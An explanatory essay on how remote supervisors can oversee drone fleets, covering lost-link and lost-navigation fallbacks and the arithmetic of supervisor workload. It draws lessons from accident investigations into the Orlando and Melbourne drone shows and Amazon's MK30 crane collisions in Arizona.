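A drone can return to its launch point only if it knows where it is. FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* gives the account of Mathew Quinn, who runs Great Lakes Drone Company and was the pilot in command. His drones were programmed to return to their launch point if the signal was disrupted, but several went into emergency landing because they had lost satellite navigation. The radio links still worked, so the drones could receive commands even though they didn't know their position. The crew recovered 145 of the 200 drones and left 55 to land in the lake.

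Quinn has an interest in how his company looks, but his account illustrates why a fleet needs separate responses to a lost link and lost navigation. A delivery company can't count on having a lake below its drones. If a drone without navigation descends from 200 feet at 10 feet a second in a 20 mph wind, it could drift nearly 600 feet before landing. Cameras or other sensors that help it hold its position would reduce the drift, though they may not work well at night or in rain.

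A delayed link is hard to recognise because the drone's icon still moves on the display. Suppose the supervisor sees a drone above an empty car park and orders it to land immediately. The displayed position is three seconds old, the supervisor takes two seconds to decide, and the command takes one second to arrive. By then, a drone flying at 60 mph is more than 500 feet past the displayed position and may be above a road. Ordering it to land in that particular car park is safer because the command specifies a place, but this works only while the drone can navigate.

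### Why average workload misleads

Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, and each needs 30 seconds of attention every two hours. The supervisor's average busy time is

20 × 30 / 7,200 = 8.3%.

This looks like an easy job, and it is if the drones need help at unrelated times. For requests that arrive at random and each take s seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of

ρs / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With ρ = 0.083 and s = 30, the average wait is about 1.4 seconds.

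Suppose a storm affects all 20 drones at once. The supervisor starts on the first drone immediately, on the second after 30 seconds, and on the last after 19 × 30 = 570 seconds, or 9.5 minutes. The average wait is nearly five minutes. The workload over two hours is still 8.3%, so a company that looked only at average workload would see no difference between this shift and an easy one.

A supervisor probably handles one drone at a time. Aerospace America reports that Langley researchers found in simulations with several aircraft that operators could focus on only one issue at once. When the researchers showed static displays with ten aircraft instead of four, operators worried that there was too much information, and the researchers concluded that a new interface would probably be necessary. One outside consultant took this to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem, but Politowicz,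 a co-author, said the number depends on what operators have to do.

Pilots can lose awareness even when their measured workload is low. According to Aptima's summary of Adams's talk on the Wing experiment, pilots' overall workload was lowest when two crewed aircraft came near the drones, but their awareness also fell.

Hiring more supervisors is an expensive solution. If each drone can safely wait two minutes, one supervisor can get to only five of the 20 drones in time. The company would need four supervisors to reach them all, and each would be busy about 2% of the time on an average day, which brings back the problem of long quiet periods.

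A single command for the whole fleet is quicker if every drone needs the same action. In a storm, drones may need different actions. A drone near its nest should return to it, while one three miles out may have to land where it is.

The fleet therefore needs an automatic fallback that keeps every drone safe for at least ten minutes without human help. Each drone has to return or land on its own at a site that no other drone is about to use, even if its link has failed. Hovering isn't enough, because a drone that uses 5% of its charge a minute would lose almost half its battery while it waited for the supervisor. The supervisor can then improve on the fallback for some drones, but no drone depends on the supervisor doing so. The company should also test the fallback with the whole fleet at once, because 20 drones that each choose the nearest landing site may all choose the same one.

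Automation can also cause the shared failure. Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024. According to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), a software update had made their laser sensors more sensitive to rain. The sensors misread rain as the ground, and the drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet up. A fall from that height takes about three and a half seconds, so no supervisor could have helped. A second height sensor of a different kind might have prevented the crashes if the motors could stop only when both sensors detected the ground.

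### What investigators found after three accidents

#### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched 500 drones under a Part 107 waiver for a holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, released its final report in September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the probable cause was that the pilot in command failed to position the show's centre over the launch site. The centre was about five metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, some of which crossed. The show's heading was also off by about seven degrees. The misalignment moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

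The pilot's screen gave him little warning. Shortly before the show, about five drones failed to accept their launch data, and the crew restarted the whole fleet. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, all systems then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. The green status evidently did not confirm that the show was in the right place. The first visible sign of trouble came at lift-off, when the drones failed to rise in even layers.

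After that, the pilot had very little time. The drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). It climbed to about 138 feet, hovered briefly and came down at up to 66 mph. At that speed, it would cover 138 feet in about a second and a half. The pilot would have had to recognise the uneven layers as a fault and stop the show before the collisions.

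The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show after losing control of 43. He told investigators that pausing the show and recovering drones in mid-air took several steps and could create new hazards. This may have been the right decision with the controls he had, and the remaining drones landed safely. But a pilot can do little to intervene when there is no quick and safe way to stop a show.

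A standard certificate would hardly have changed the outcome. The pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years, and the Part 107 test has no questions about aligning a show. An independent check before launch might well have caught the error, but Sky Elements had no formal process for one. The pilot said that waiting five or ten minutes and going through his checklist again might have made the difference. The company now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, a second person to verify the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings.

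Before take-off, a display could have drawn the drones' measured positions over the planned grid and blocked the launch if the two didn't match. Software could also have caught two less obvious mistakes. Only 498 of the 500 drones received the adjusted centre, and the pilot's laptop had an old setting for the geofence, the virtual boundary around the show, with a buffer of five metres instead of the company's new standard of one. The larger buffer presumably let stray drones get closer to the crowd.

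#### The Amazon drones and the crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30s flew into the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, carries the factual report on the first drone, which gives no probable cause and doesn't describe what its remote supervisor saw. It does give a useful sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
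| 06:58 | Ground crew scan the area's rooftops and find no obstructions |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | First drone starts climbing to leave the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop, about 150 feet from the crane and 200 feet above ground |
| About 09:58 | Second drone hits the crane |

The crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up within about an hour of the morning scan, so it stood in the drones' path for nearly two hours without appearing in Amazon's checks. A crane doesn't broadcast its position, so a traffic map wouldn't show it. Unless the drone's sensors detected the crane and raised an alert, the supervisor, with or without a pilot's certificate, probably had no way to know about it before the first collision.

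The second collision looks easier to prevent, because a supervisor who saw the first drone's data stop and paused departures would have kept the second drone on the ground. The first drone took about 100 seconds to reach the crane. If the second flew a similar route at a similar speed, it left around 09:56, roughly seven minutes after the first stopped sending data. The time of the second collision comes from the separate record on that drone, also at NTSB Reports.

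It is unclear whether anyone saw a lost-link alert in those seven minutes or knew what it meant. A supervisor used to harmless link losses may wait to see whether this one is harmless too. The company could remove this choice with an automatic rule. If a drone unexpectedly stopped reporting, no other drone would use that route until someone knew why. The rule would delay some parcels needlessly, but avoiding a second crash matters more.

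To prevent the first collision, Amazon needed newer information about obstacles or a drone that could reliably avoid a crane by itself. A display could have shown that the last scan was nearly three hours old, but that would have helped only if the company had a limit on how old a scan could be. Even hourly scans could miss a crane that goes up in half an hour.

#### The Melbourne swarm

In July 2023, a pilot launched 500 drones for a light show over Melbourne's Docklands. He soon noticed, both by eye and from errors on his computer, that many were out of position, according to *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. The swarm then moved automatically towards the show area. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* describes how the errors on the screen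 became more severe on the way. More than 400 drones were lost.

This pilot could see the problem, so a clearer display might not have saved the swarm. The investigators stressed effective checklists, knowledge of everything the system can do, and alerts that draw the pilot's attention. Training on that particular system would provide this knowledge better than a general drone certificate. The software could also have required the drones to be in position before they moved on, or required the pilot to confirm the next stage. With required confirmation, the swarm would wait over the launch site if the pilot hesitated for a few seconds, instead of continuing until he intervened.
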